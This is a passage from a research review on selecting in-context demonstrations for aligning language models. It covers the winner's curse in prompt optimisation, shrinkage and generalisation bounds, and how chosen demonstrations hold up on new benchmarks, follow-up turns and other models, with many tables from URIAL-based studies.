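On TREC, the reported gains are nearly the same for both set sizes, but the true gain is twice as large for the instruction chosen with 256 items. So a reported gain alone can't show which search worked better.

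Gains were overstated by more with GEPA, an optimiser that repeatedly rewrites an instruction based on its failures. Starting from an already good program and using 16 scoring items, the reported gains were 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula gives. One would expect it to exceed the formula when earlier scores on the same items have determined which candidates exist.

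### From right answers to graded preferences

These tasks all have right answers, but the derivation depends only on the true spread and the error, so the same curse should affect a judge's grades. The noise in the worked example is also realistic compared with these studies. If two candidates have independent errors of 1.2 points per input, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, or 42% of a scale four points wide. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the corresponding figure for an instruction and its rewrite was about 17 to 45%.

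The problem is probably somewhat worse when scoring preferences. Hu and Tang's models always chose the most probable next word, and a fixed rule marked the answers. When a model samples its answers and a judge grades them inconsistently, both add to $e$. Some criteria also apply to only a few inputs. If only ten of 50 questions test safety, the error in the safety score is more than twice what it would be if all 50 did.

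Grades have the advantage of being finer than right-or-wrong marks. In three of the ten MIPROv2 runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for first place and the optimiser returned the original instruction. Averages of grades from 1 to 5 seldom tie, but a win by 0.02 points may be no more informative than a tie.

A larger difference is that a judge can make the same kind of error every time, such as overrating long answers. Scoring on new questions removes the luck from a score, but the judge's bias remains.

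### Are demonstrations less prone to this than instructions?

Wan and colleagues found a smaller gap between validation and test accuracy for optimised demonstrations than for optimised instructions, in every combination of model and task they compared. On the knowledge test MMLU, where the validation sets were much smaller, optimising instructions raised validation accuracy at least as much as optimising demonstrations did, but the improvement did not carry over to the test questions.

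Two explanations are plausible, and the study does not separate them. Demonstration sets may differ more in true quality, and the overstatement, $e^2\kappa/\sigma$, falls as the true spread grows. The other explanation is that the instruction optimisers wrote new candidates in response to validation results, whereas the simplest demonstration search drew 32 random sets and kept the best.

If the first explanation is right, the advantage may not hold for a pool that a model has rewritten into one style, as in RIDE, because rewriting probably makes the candidates more alike. Wan and colleagues also note that they did not test longer open-ended answers or measures of safety.

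Their results also show that selection can fail even with demonstrations. On a suite of hard reasoning tasks with PaLM 2, the best of 32 random sets reached 71.2% on the test questions, against 66.9% for a single random set. On MMLU, the scores were 72.8% and 72.1%, a gain of only 0.7 points. This may be because the validation sets were small, or because the choice of demonstrations matters less on MMLU.

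Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, studied selection among 64 candidates, each combining an instruction template, a rule for retrieving demonstrations and a layout. If $M$ candidates are equally good, the highest-scoring one will appear better than it is by roughly the per-input standard deviation times $\sqrt{2\ln M / k}$, where $k$ is the number of scoring inputs. This is the $s = 0$ case of the formula above, with an approximation for $\kappa$ that is too high when there are few candidates. In 24,000 selection trials on Banking77, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, the overstatement grew with the number of candidates and shrank with the number of inputs, as this expression implies. So luck can also inflate the winning score when demonstrations are being chosen, at least when the search varies them together with the instruction.

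### What a generalisation bound guarantees

The formula gives an average and relies on assumptions about how candidates vary. A generalisation bound avoids those assumptions. It is an upper limit on a prompt's true error that holds with a stated probability, provided that the scoring inputs are independent draws from the same source as future ones. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, start from a standard bound. For a single chosen prompt $p$, with errors between 0 and 1, it becomes

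$$R(p) \le \hat{R}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(p)} + \ln\frac{m}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

Here $\hat{R}(p)$ is the error on $m$ scoring inputs, $R(p)$ is the true error, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $P(p)$ is the probability that the researcher assigned to prompt $p$ before scoring. The bound holds for every possible prompt at once, so it holds for the winner, however the search found it. The guarantee is weaker for prompts with a smaller $P(p)$.

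Madras and colleagues use a language model to assign these probabilities, so that short, natural prompts for the task get high ones. They used a variant of this bound to search for a hate speech detection prompt with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 150 to 300 examples. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" had the best guarantee, a true error of at most 46.8% with 90% confidence. Its error on test examples was 11.2%. For a handwritten prompt and a prior with no information about the task, the limit was 198%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%. These results come from one dataset, and Madras and colleagues say the best bound may not be low enough to be useful.

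A long demonstration would be very improbable as free text, but a researcher who picks from a fixed pool can give each of the $K$ candidates probability $1/K$. The first term under the root is then $\ln K$, or 4.6 for 100 candidates. With 50 inputs and $\delta = 0.1$, the allowance is 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.3 points on a scale from 1 to 5. With 500 inputs, it is 0.46 points on the 1-to-5 scale. An allowance of that size could still let a researcher rule out a very bad demonstration, but it is too large to distinguish between demonstrations that differ by a tenth of a point.

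Li and Long put an upper limit on the average overstatement instead of the worst likely one. For the same 100 candidates and 50 inputs, their limit is 0.86 points, while the overstatement in the worked example was 0.37. They prove that no guarantee of this kind can shrink faster as inputs are added, so a tighter estimate has to come from assumptions about the candidates. They also tried choosing candidates at random, favoring higher scores, because a choice that depends less on the scores needs a smaller allowance for overstatement. This gave the best guarantees of the methods they compared, and held-out accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the accuracy from always taking the top scorer.

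### Which remedies work?

Scoring candidates on more inputs reliably reduces how much luck inflates the winning score. It improves the choice only where candidates really differ, as on TREC in Hu and Tang's loops. GEPA is an exception that depends on the budget. Its held-out gains did not grow with the size of the scoring set, but the same number of evaluations let it examine 91 candidates with 16 items and only nine with 256.

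Shrinkage takes no extra evaluations. Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian adjustments of this kind, and the simplest version multiplies the winner's lead over the average by $h^2$, which reduces it from 0.49 to 0.13. When every candidate is tested on the same number of inputs, the ranking doesn't change, but the researcher gets a realistic estimate of how much the choice helps.

To estimate $h^2$, we estimate $s^2$ by subtracting the error variance, calculated from the scores on individual inputs, from the variance of the candidates' average scores. The estimate is rough. In the worked example, it would typically put the true lead between 0.07 and 0.17.

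Hu and Tang compared shrinkage with a final measurement on new items. The table shows the error in a loop's reported gain, in percentage points, where the typical error is the root-mean-square error. The average true gain with 16 scoring items was 6.2 points.

| How to estimate the gain | Extra evaluations | Average bias, 16 scoring items | Typical error, 16 scoring items | Typical error, 256 scoring items |
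|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on the scoring set | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| The same, after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| 64 new items | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 128 new items | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Shrinkage removed nearly all of the average bias, but the estimate for a given model and task could still be off by several points in either direction, because shrinkage can't correct an error that all the candidates share. A held-out measurement has no such bias, but it can be imprecise. When candidates were scored on 256 items, the original scores had a smaller typical error than a measurement on 64 new items.

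Confirming the winner on a second set did less well. Hu and Tang picked the best rewrite on half of the scoring items and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. With 16 items in total, whole runs ended 1.6 points lower than runs that simply kept the best scorer, a difference that could easily be chance. On TREC with the 7B model, the gap was 6.4 points. Each decision rests on only eight items, so the rule rejects many good changes along with the lucky ones.

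The confirmation rule looked better on isolated decisions with fresh items. There, keeping the best scorer lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, while confirmation left it roughly unchanged. Choosing once from a fixed pool of demonstrations is closer to these isolated decisions than to a loop of 20 rounds.

A second set may be more useful for reranking a shortlist. In the worked example, a researcher could score all 100 candidates on 50 inputs, test the top ten on another 450, and rank those ten by their scores on all 500. Under the same assumptions, the winner's true lead would be about 0.20. Scoring every candidate on 500 inputs would raise it to 0.22, but would take 50,000 answers instead of 9,500. CASE, the bandit method from Purohit and colleagues, similarly concentrates its model calls on close contenders. In both cases, the winner's score was used to select it, so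 the winner still needs a separate measurement.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) recommends dividing the labelled data into three parts. Researchers write and revise prompts on 10 to 20% of the data, compare a fixed list of candidates on 40 to 60%, and test the winner on the remaining 20 to 30%.

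*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes fuller use of a small dataset by freezing a shortlist, splitting a separate pool of items many times into a scoring part and a held-out part, and averaging the held-out results. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default. However, the estimate describes a rule for choosing candidates rather than a particular winner. In the main experiments, a candidate that scored ten percentage points higher got only about 10% more weight, so the result is close to an average over the shortlist. A researcher who plans to use the single best demonstration set needs a held-out score for that set.

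The held-out set also has to be large enough. In the worked example, the winner's true lead over one typical candidate is 0.13. A 95% confidence interval around that lead would need about 680 inputs to exclude zero, if the two candidates' errors are independent. Testing both candidates on that many inputs takes about 1,400 answers, compared with 5,000 for the original scoring. If a disappointing result leads the researcher to choose other demonstrations, the held-out inputs have become part of the scoring set, and the next measurement needs new ones.

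## Do the chosen demonstrations work on new questions, longer conversations and other models?

A held-out set shows how demonstrations do on more questions like the ones used to score them. In practice, other things change as well. People ask kinds of question that the scoring set left out, they ask follow-up questions, and sooner or later the developer switches to another model. A chosen set of demonstrations can therefore face four tests, roughly in order of difficulty:

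- new questions of the same kind as the scoring set
- a different benchmark, with other kinds of question and often another way of grading
- a longer conversation, when the demonstrations show only single questions and answers
- a different model from the one that produced the scores

| Method | New questions | Different benchmark | Second turn | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, Zhao and colleagues | Not tested | Mixed | Not part of the search | Mixed |
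| RIDE, Hua and colleagues | About level with URIAL | Factual set ahead of URIAL | Mixed | About level with URIAL |
| DRPO, Singla and colleagues | Ahead of URIAL | Not tested | Not tested | Ahead of URIAL with one shared pool |
| PICLe, Choi and Li | Ahead of random choice | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Only the PICLe result compares chosen demonstrations with random ones. The other three methods use URIAL as the baseline, so their results show whether a prompt works but not whether choosing the demonstrations helped.

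AlpacaEval is also a less demanding test of RIDE than a separate benchmark would be, because it overlaps with just-eval-instruct, the source of RIDE's scoring queries. A random sample of 50 queries from just-eval-instruct would contain about 21 AlpacaEval instructions. That is too few to inflate a score on all 805 instructions, but the overlap makes AlpacaEval closer to a test on new questions of the same kind.

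### A greedy search on MT-Bench

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues started from URIAL's three demonstrations and searched for three more:

1. They drew 100 examples at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 questions and answers that combine randomly chosen skills, such as digital proficiency and developing training programs.
2. They added each example to the URIAL prompt as a fourth demonstration. The base model answered the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4-Turbo graded the answers, and the example with the highest average stayed in the prompt.
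3. They repeated this for a fifth and a sixth demonstration. To save computation, they dropped candidates whose prompts had scored below a threshold of 6.2.
4. GPT-4, the benchmark's usual judge, graded the resulting prompts.

They then tried the same prompts on AlpacaEval 2.0, which they had not used in the search. The AlpacaEval figures below are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-Turbo, in percent.

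| Demonstrations | Llama-3.1-8B: MT-Bench, first turn | Llama-3.1-8B: AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral-7B-v0.2: MT-Bench, first turn | Mistral-7B-v0.2: AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL (3) | 6.95 | 7.28 | 7.00 | 8.22 |
| URIAL + 1 found by search | 7.61 | 8.61 | 7.52 | 7.53 |
| URIAL + 2 | 7.77 | 8.16 | 7.47 | 7.78 |
| URIAL + 3 | 7.81 | 8.19 | 7.43 | 8.55 |

On MT-Bench, all six searched prompts beat URIAL by about half a point or more. On AlpacaEval, all three Llama prompts beat URIAL, but two of the three Mistral prompts did worse. Llama's best prompt had six demonstrations on MT-Bench but four on AlpacaEval. A plain win rate near 8% on 805 questions has a standard error of up to about one point, so most of the AlpacaEval differences could be noise.

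#### Why a second judge doesn't remove the overfitting

One reason Zhao and colleagues gave for searching with GPT-4-Turbo was to reduce overfitting to the benchmark score, which comes from GPT-4. A change of judge can remove only the part of the luck that comes from the judge. Let $m_{c,j}$ be the average grade that judge $j$ gives to candidate $c$:

$$m_{c,j} = \theta_c + \xi_c + \eta_{c,j}.$$

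Here $\theta_c$ is the candidate's true quality over all questions, $\xi_c$ is how much better or worse its answers are on these 80 questions than on questions in general, and $\eta_{c,j}$ is the judge's error. The search favors candidates with a high $\xi_c$ and a high $\eta_{c,j}$ from GPT-4-Turbo. Grading the winner again with GPT-4 replaces GPT-4-Turbo's error with GPT-4's but doesn't change $\xi_c$, because the questions are the same. The answers are probably the same too, since the researchers ran the models at temperature zero.

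If the judges were perfect, the second grading would correct nothing. Suppose the 100 candidates are equally good and the quality of their answers to any one question has a standard deviation of 2 points. Their averages over 80 questions would then have a standard deviation of about 0.22, and the best of the 100 would look about 0.56 points better than the average candidate. A second perfect judge would find the same 0.56-point lead. The 2-point standard deviation is a guess, but the resulting lead is about as large as the measured gains from the fourth demonstration, which were 0.66 on Llama and 0.52 on Mistral.

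Luck is unlikely to explain all of those gains, because most of the 100 candidates raised the search score above URIAL's. But this also suggests that any decent fourth demonstration might have done nearly as well. The paper does not report how URIAL plus one random SkillMix example performs on AlpacaEval, which would have shown how much the search contributed there.

In the nearest comparison, a separate AlpacaEval experiment by Zhao and colleagues, random SkillMix examples did better than the searched prompts. The experiment apparently left out URIAL's demonstrations. Three random examples gave win rates of 12.5% on Mistral and 11.6% on Llama, compared with 8.6% on both for the best searched prompts. Even one random example gave 12.0% on Mistral. All the searched prompts kept URIAL's three demonstrations and placed them after the new ones, right before the user's question, so URIAL's style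 may have influenced the answers most. On AlpacaEval, replacing URIAL would have helped much more than searching for additions to it.

Studies of tasks also give mixed results when the demonstrations and the test questions come from different sources. In *S-GRADES* (2026), models graded students' work using five examples from another dataset. When both datasets contained short answers, all the models graded moderately worse, though still reasonably well. But Gemini 2.5 Flash graded one set of essays better with examples from a different kind of dataset, which included formal letters and compositions. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), eight demonstrations as complex as the test problem helped with some of the harder reasoning problems, while eight simpler ones made no significant difference.

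### Adding more demonstrations instead of choosing them

With a long context window, a researcher could skip the search and put in many good examples. Zhao and colleagues tried up to 50 random SkillMix examples with Mistral and up to 250 with Llama, and repeated each draw five times. First-turn MT-Bench scores rose up to about 10 to 30 demonstrations and then levelled off. With more than 100, Llama's scores fell slightly. The pattern on AlpacaEval was similar:

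| Random demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| 30 | 12.5 | 13.9 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 15.5 |

Earlier studies of translation, summarisation and classification, by contrast, had found clear benefits from many examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model can infer a style of response from demonstrations, but that the signal is too weak for a large number of demonstrations to add much. A simpler possibility is that ten answers already show nearly everything about the style.

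Searching for demonstrations saved space in the prompt. On MT-Bench, adding one searched demonstration to URIAL matched the best average score from any number of random ones. But the comparison favors the search, because only the searched demonstration was chosen using the same questions it was scored on.

The quality of the pool also mattered. Three random examples from Evol-Instruct, a larger and less carefully built dataset, did worse than URIAL on the first turn. But a greedy search for Mistral on Evol-Instruct produced a prompt with three additions that scored 7.68 on MT-Bench and 9.2% on AlpacaEval, both better than the equivalent prompt from SkillMix. Searching may therefore help more when the pool is uneven, because there are more poor examples to avoid.

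### Follow-up questions

On MT-Bench's follow-up questions, models using URIAL did much worse than their tuned versions. Llama-3-70B scored 7.71 on the first question and 5.09 on the follow-up, while the tuned version scored 8.96 and 8.51. The base version of GPT-4 dropped from 7.96 to 5.04.

The demonstrations seem to partly cause the low second-turn scores. When Zhao and colleagues tested every subset of URIAL's three demonstrations on Mistral-7B-v0.2, larger subsets raised the first-turn score and lowered the second-turn score. As they added random SkillMix examples, the second-turn score kept falling, until it was below the base model's score with no demonstrations. All of these examples end after one answer, so the model may learn to treat every message as a new question.

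To test this explanation, they had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and an answer to single-turn examples. The last two prompts but one in this table contain two-turn demonstrations:

| Prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2: turn 1 | Mistral-7B-v0.2: turn 2 | Llama-3.1-8B: turn 1 | Llama-3.1-8B: turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 6.52 | 5.68 | 6.25 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.95 | 5.31 |
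| URIAL, each extended to two turns | 7.18 | 5.68 | 7.31 | 6.44 |
| URIAL + 3 two-turn SkillMix examples | 7.20 | 6.31 | 7.22 | 6.71 |
| Tuned version, no demonstrations | 8.06 | 7.21 | 8.27 | 7.73 |

Three two-turn SkillMix examples closed about half of the gap between URIAL and the tuned version on the second turn. The prompt also had a line introducing each group of examples, such as "Here are 3 multi-turn examples". Without those lines, the second-turn scores were lower (5.88 and 6.43). Using six two-turn examples was no better than using three.

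The greedy search used only first-turn scores, and RIDE's value impact uses single queries, so both methods could choose demonstrations that harm later turns of a conversation. On Mistral-7B-v0.1, RIDE's factual set still scored 6.22 on the second turn against URIAL's 5.44, although all its demonstrations are single-turn. On Llama-2-7B it was slightly behind, at 3.84 against 3.91. A researcher who expects follow-up questions should include them in the scoring set. None of these studies tests conversations longer than two turns, so they don't show whether the effect of a few demonstrations fades over a long chat.

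### Fine-tuning on the same examples

Good examples can also serve as training data for the model. Zhao and colleagues compared prompting with supervised fine-tuning, using the same number of SkillMix examples for each.

Demonstrations make good use of a very small dataset. On the first turn, Mistral did about equally well with prompting and fine-tuning for up to 50 examples. Beyond that, more examples kept improving fine-tuning but not prompting. Llama did better with prompting than with fine-tuning when given 3 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best result from prompting, which took 20 to 30.

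On the second turn, fine-tuning did better than prompting for both models. With more data, fine-tuned Mistral nearly matched the official tuned version, even though it was trained only on single-turn examples. Putting the same examples in the prompt lowered the second-turn score.

One measurement suggests that the two methods work differently. On 25 SkillMix answers, URIAL changed the base Mistral model's next-token probabilities mainly at the first few tokens, while fine-tuning on only three examples changed them more and throughout the answer. As with Lin and colleagues' token rankings, this probably understates URIAL's effect, because both models were continuing an existing good answer.

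### Moving the demonstrations to another model

Zhao and colleagues used the demonstrations found in Evol-Instruct for Mistral-7B-v0.2, unchanged, with two other base models. The table shows the change from URIAL alone, in first-turn points for MT-Bench (MT) and percentage points for AlpacaEval 2.0 (AE).

| Added demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2: MT | Mistral-7B-v0.2: AE | Llama-2-7B-80k: MT | Llama-2-7B-80k: AE | Mixtral-8x22B: MT | Mixtral-8x22B: AE |
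|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.47 | −0.18 | +0.37 | −0.31 | +0.08 | +0.97 |
| 2 | +0.70 | +0.29 | +0.38 | +0.03 | −0.49 | −1.57 |
| 3 | +0.69 | +1.13 | −0.09 | +1.10 | +0.30 | −0.09 |

The average MT-Bench gain was 0.62 on Mistral, the model used for the search, and only 0.09 on the other two models. The questions were the same, so most of the original gain was specific to Mistral. The demonstrations may have suited Mistral better, and some of the gain was probably luck in the answers it wrote. This experiment can't separate the two effects.

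URIAL may have the same problem. It was developed with Llama-2 and Mistral-7B-v0.1, and on the first turn it beat the tuned versions of Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 but not those of any newer model. Much of that could be because newer tuned models are better, but URIAL's first-turn score also fell from 7.49 on Mistral-7B-v0.1 to 6.99 on v0.2, which is harder to explain that way.

DRPO's shared demonstrations can't be overfitted to one model's responses, because Singla and colleagues graded them without running the models that would use them.

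#### Evidence from tasks

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Zhao and colleagues' transfer test for preferences with newer models. On tasks with right answers, demonstrations chosen with a small model usually remain useful to a larger one. In the D.Va study, Zhang and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter Llama to choose demonstrations for the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions, and saw the same negligible loss with both. In the GenICL study, Zhang and colleagues chose demonstrations with GPT-Neo 2.7B and improved the results of two Llama models. Purohit and colleagues chose sets with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, reused them with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and also report good performance.

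These results don't always show that the choice mattered. *Efficient and Effective In-context Demonstration Selection with Coreset* (2025) used two smaller models to choose image-and-text demonstrations for GPT-4. On a test of distinguishing similar categories, GPT-4 scored 77.5 with no demonstrations, 85.8 with random ones and 88.5 or 89.4 with chosen ones, so about three quarters of the gain came from having demonstrations at all. On questions about ordinary images, GPT-4 did slightly better with no demonstrations (83.9) than with chosen ones (83.6 and 83.7).

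Very short demonstrations may transfer less reliably. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes an experiment that minimised few-shot prompts for one model and then ran them on five others. The prompt minimised for Gemma-2-9B followed the required constraints 96.7% of the time on the other models, while the one minimised for Qwen-2.5-32B failed on all five. Prompts that kept a longer example tended to transfer more accurately. Shortening a prompt for one model may remove material that another model needs.

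Optimised instructions have a more uneven record:

- With current models on chess puzzles, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports gains in 31 of 49 transfers and losses in 16. One prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.5% to 17.6%.
- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), system prompts moved among 11 models changed accuracy on a logical inference test by −1.4% on average.
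- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) reports that prompts optimised on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, but by less, and were sometimes worse than the starting prompt.
- In *APO-DD* (2026), one type of prompt that consistently helped Qwen3.5-9B mostly fell below the starting prompt on Gemma-4-12B.

*Surrogate Fidelity* explains that a prompt adapted to one model's failures doesn't generally fix another's. Demonstrations chosen by value impact could have the same weakness, because the score is higher for demonstrations that correct the faults of the model used for scoring. A team that changes models should therefore at least remeasure its demonstrations on the new one.

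### Tuned and reasoning models

Most of the direct evidence on alignment comes from base models, but most people use tuned ones. When Zhao and colleagues used URIAL with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, its MT-Bench score fell from 7.92 to 7.58 on the first turn and from 7.18 to 6.48 on the second. Adding SkillMix examples did not help. The tuned model could already answer the questions, and the demonstrations seem to have made its style worse.

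Singla and colleagues found the opposite on just-eval-instruct. URIAL raised the average score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 4.07 to 4.26, and DRPO raised it to 4.40. URIAL's largest gain was in engagement, from 3.76 to 4.27, while helpfulness barely changed (4.43 to 4.48). MT-Bench gives each answer a single grade and includes mathematics and coding, where a friendlier tone does little to raise the grade. Demonstrations can still change a tuned model's style, but whether that is an improvement depends on the judge's criteria.

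*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on preferences with somewhat newer models. They showed examples from one source, such as one person's survey answers, to base and tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and asked each model to predict the next answer. The tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On ordinary tests of ability, also with examples in the prompt, tuning helped in 8 of 24 comparisons and hurt in 2.

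Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning gives a model strong expectations that a few examples can't override. If so, demonstrations would be better at bringing out a manner the tuned model already has than at moving it towards an unusual preference. However, the losses were often small, such as 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points on answers to the World Values Survey. The researchers also did not choose their examples by score, so better-chosen ones might have done more.

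No published study appears to have tested a fixed set of demonstrations, chosen by alignment score, on a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before answering. Demonstrations can lower these models' accuracy on tasks. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models closely related problems with high-quality worked solutions as demonstrations. One demonstration lowered accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems by roughly 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. The losses were smaller on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, at 4 to 8% with three demonstrations.

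Wang and colleagues identified two causes. The models sometimes took a similar-looking problem for the same problem and copied its steps. In one case, a model reused a method that did not fit because both problems mentioned the digits 1 to 8. In other cases, the models failed to pick out the useful strategy from the worked solution. To avoid the copying, the researchers had the model write down the general lessons from a demonstration and then solve the new problem without seeing the original solution. This raised the AIME score of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, from 34% to 48%. The gain for o1-mini, a reasoning model, was 2.7 points.

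Copying may be less of a problem for alignment, where demonstrations are often included so that the model will copy their manner. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that worked examples no longer improved the reasoning of recent strong models, and mainly made their output follow the format people expected. That effect would be enough for someone who wants a particular format or tone.

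A long chain of thought could still weaken the effect. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) hypothesizes that reasoning text disrupts learning from the demonstrations by separating them from the answer. Moving the reasoning before the demonstrations improved performance substantially. The tasks required models to infer a pattern from examples, and nobody seems to have run the same test on tone or values.

Current models can still learn from demonstrations. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra had to work out positions in an unfamiliar network of fruit names, and its accuracy passed 80% with 32 demonstrations. Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus also benefited. Reasoning was off for GPT-6.1-Terra and Qwen3.7-Plus and set to low for Gemini, so the result doesn't show how much demonstrations help when these models reason at length first.

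## What in a demonstration changes the answers?

A demonstration can raise the alignment score by changing the style of the answers, their content or the values they express. These changes differ in how widely they carry over to new questions. Answering in numbered points can spread to almost any question, including ones where it doesn't help. Facts about renewable energy help only with questions about energy. A change in values, such as more concern for people outside the conversation, should show up even in dilemmas that look nothing like the demonstration. For small base models, most of the evidence suggests that the change is in style, and judge models sometimes give higher scores for style alone.

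### Matching answers to questions

Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of a demonstration are necessary by removing or swapping the questions or answers. They did this with URIAL's three demonstrations and with a set of six that added the three from their greedy search. GPT-4 graded the responses to MT-Bench's opening questions out of 10.

| Contents of the demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
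|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Answers shifted by one place | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

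With three demonstrations, the answers alone produced more than 80% of the gain. The models hardly needed to see the questions, as one would expect if URIAL mainly conveys a writing style. With six demonstrations, the answers alone produced only about half of the gain, so seeing each question with its answer seems to add something. But the true difference is probably smaller. The greedy search picked three of the six demonstrations for their scores on these same 80 questions, with the correct answers in place, so luck inflates the bottom row more than the others.

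Wrong answers did a lot of harm. With shifted answers, Llama scored 2.13, close to the minimum of 1. This may be because shifted answers still follow a consistent rule, and a model that picks up the rule may respond to the wrong question. But the figures are inconsistent across models. Mistral did much better with the same shift and did worst with answers from other categories.

This looks like the opposite of a well-known result about classification. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six models, with up to 175 billion weights, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Performance usually fell by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. They concluded that the demonstrations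 helped mainly by showing which labels exist, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out an answer.

The two results conflict less than they seem. A random label, such as "negative" for a glowing film review, is still one of the permitted labels in the right format. The closest equivalent in Zhao and colleagues' experiment is a random answer from the same category, such as the answer to a different coding question. With three demonstrations, these answers reduced performance far less than answers from other categories did, but they still eliminated the whole gain, whereas Min and colleagues found that random labels kept most of it. An answer of several paragraphs contains much more evidence that it doesn't match the question than a one-word label does.

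### Sampling settings and the rest of the prompt

Some of the improvement that people credit to demonstrations comes from the generation settings. Lin and colleagues ran URIAL at temperature zero with a penalty for repeating words, whereas MT-Bench's defaults have no such penalty and vary the temperature by topic. When Zhao and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-v0.2 URIAL's settings but no demonstrations, it scored 6.61, against 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score depended heavily on the temperature, but nearly all settings gave similar results once URIAL was in the prompt. Changing the settings along with the prompt will therefore overstate the demonstrations' effect.

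Demonstrations do matter. One random SkillMix example quadrupled the same model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and longer answers alone are unlikely to explain the rise.

*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* divides URIAL's prompt into a system prompt, demonstrations and a format, which is the set of markers that show where each question and answer begins. The researchers tried every combination of the three on Llama-2, using 100 ordinary and 100 safety questions from just-eval-instruct. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5.

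| Parts included | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |
| Format | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| System prompt | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 |
| Format and system prompt | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| Demonstrations | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Demonstrations and format | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.79 |
| Demonstrations and system prompt | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.77 |
| All three | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |

Every prompt with demonstrations scored higher than every prompt without them, even when the models differed in size. The 1.74 is a glitch, because in 161 of 200 cases the model repeated the prompt's labels instead of answering. The one clear benefit of the system prompt was that adding it to the demonstrations raised the 7B model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00.

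The demonstrations mostly made the answers fuller and friendlier. When the 70B model already had the format and system prompt, adding demonstrations raised depth by 1.67 points and engagement by 1.71, but factuality by only 0.64 and clarity by only 0.38. The average answer also grew from 94 words to 175.

URIAL looks weaker on tests with fixed marking rules. The table gives percentage scores for URIAL, the bare base model and the tuned chat model on two such tests. IF-Eval checks whether a response obeys instructions that a program can verify, and Natural Questions tests factual knowledge.

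| Model | IF-Eval: base | IF-Eval: URIAL | IF-Eval: tuned | Natural Questions: base | Natural Questions: URIAL | Natural Questions: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 26.5 | 20.6 | 41.5 | 30.7 | 27.5 | 18.6 |
| 13B | 30.0 | 25.0 | 44.3 | 36.3 | 30.2 | 21.8 |
| 70B | 30.9 | 31.1 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 34.3 | 29.4 |

The prompt that more than doubled the judge's grades did not help the models follow checkable instructions, and it made the two smaller models worse at following them. The drop on Natural Questions is harder to interpret because the marking rule checks the first sentence for the correct answer, and URIAL teaches the model to use that sentence for a greeting.

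### The wording of a refusal

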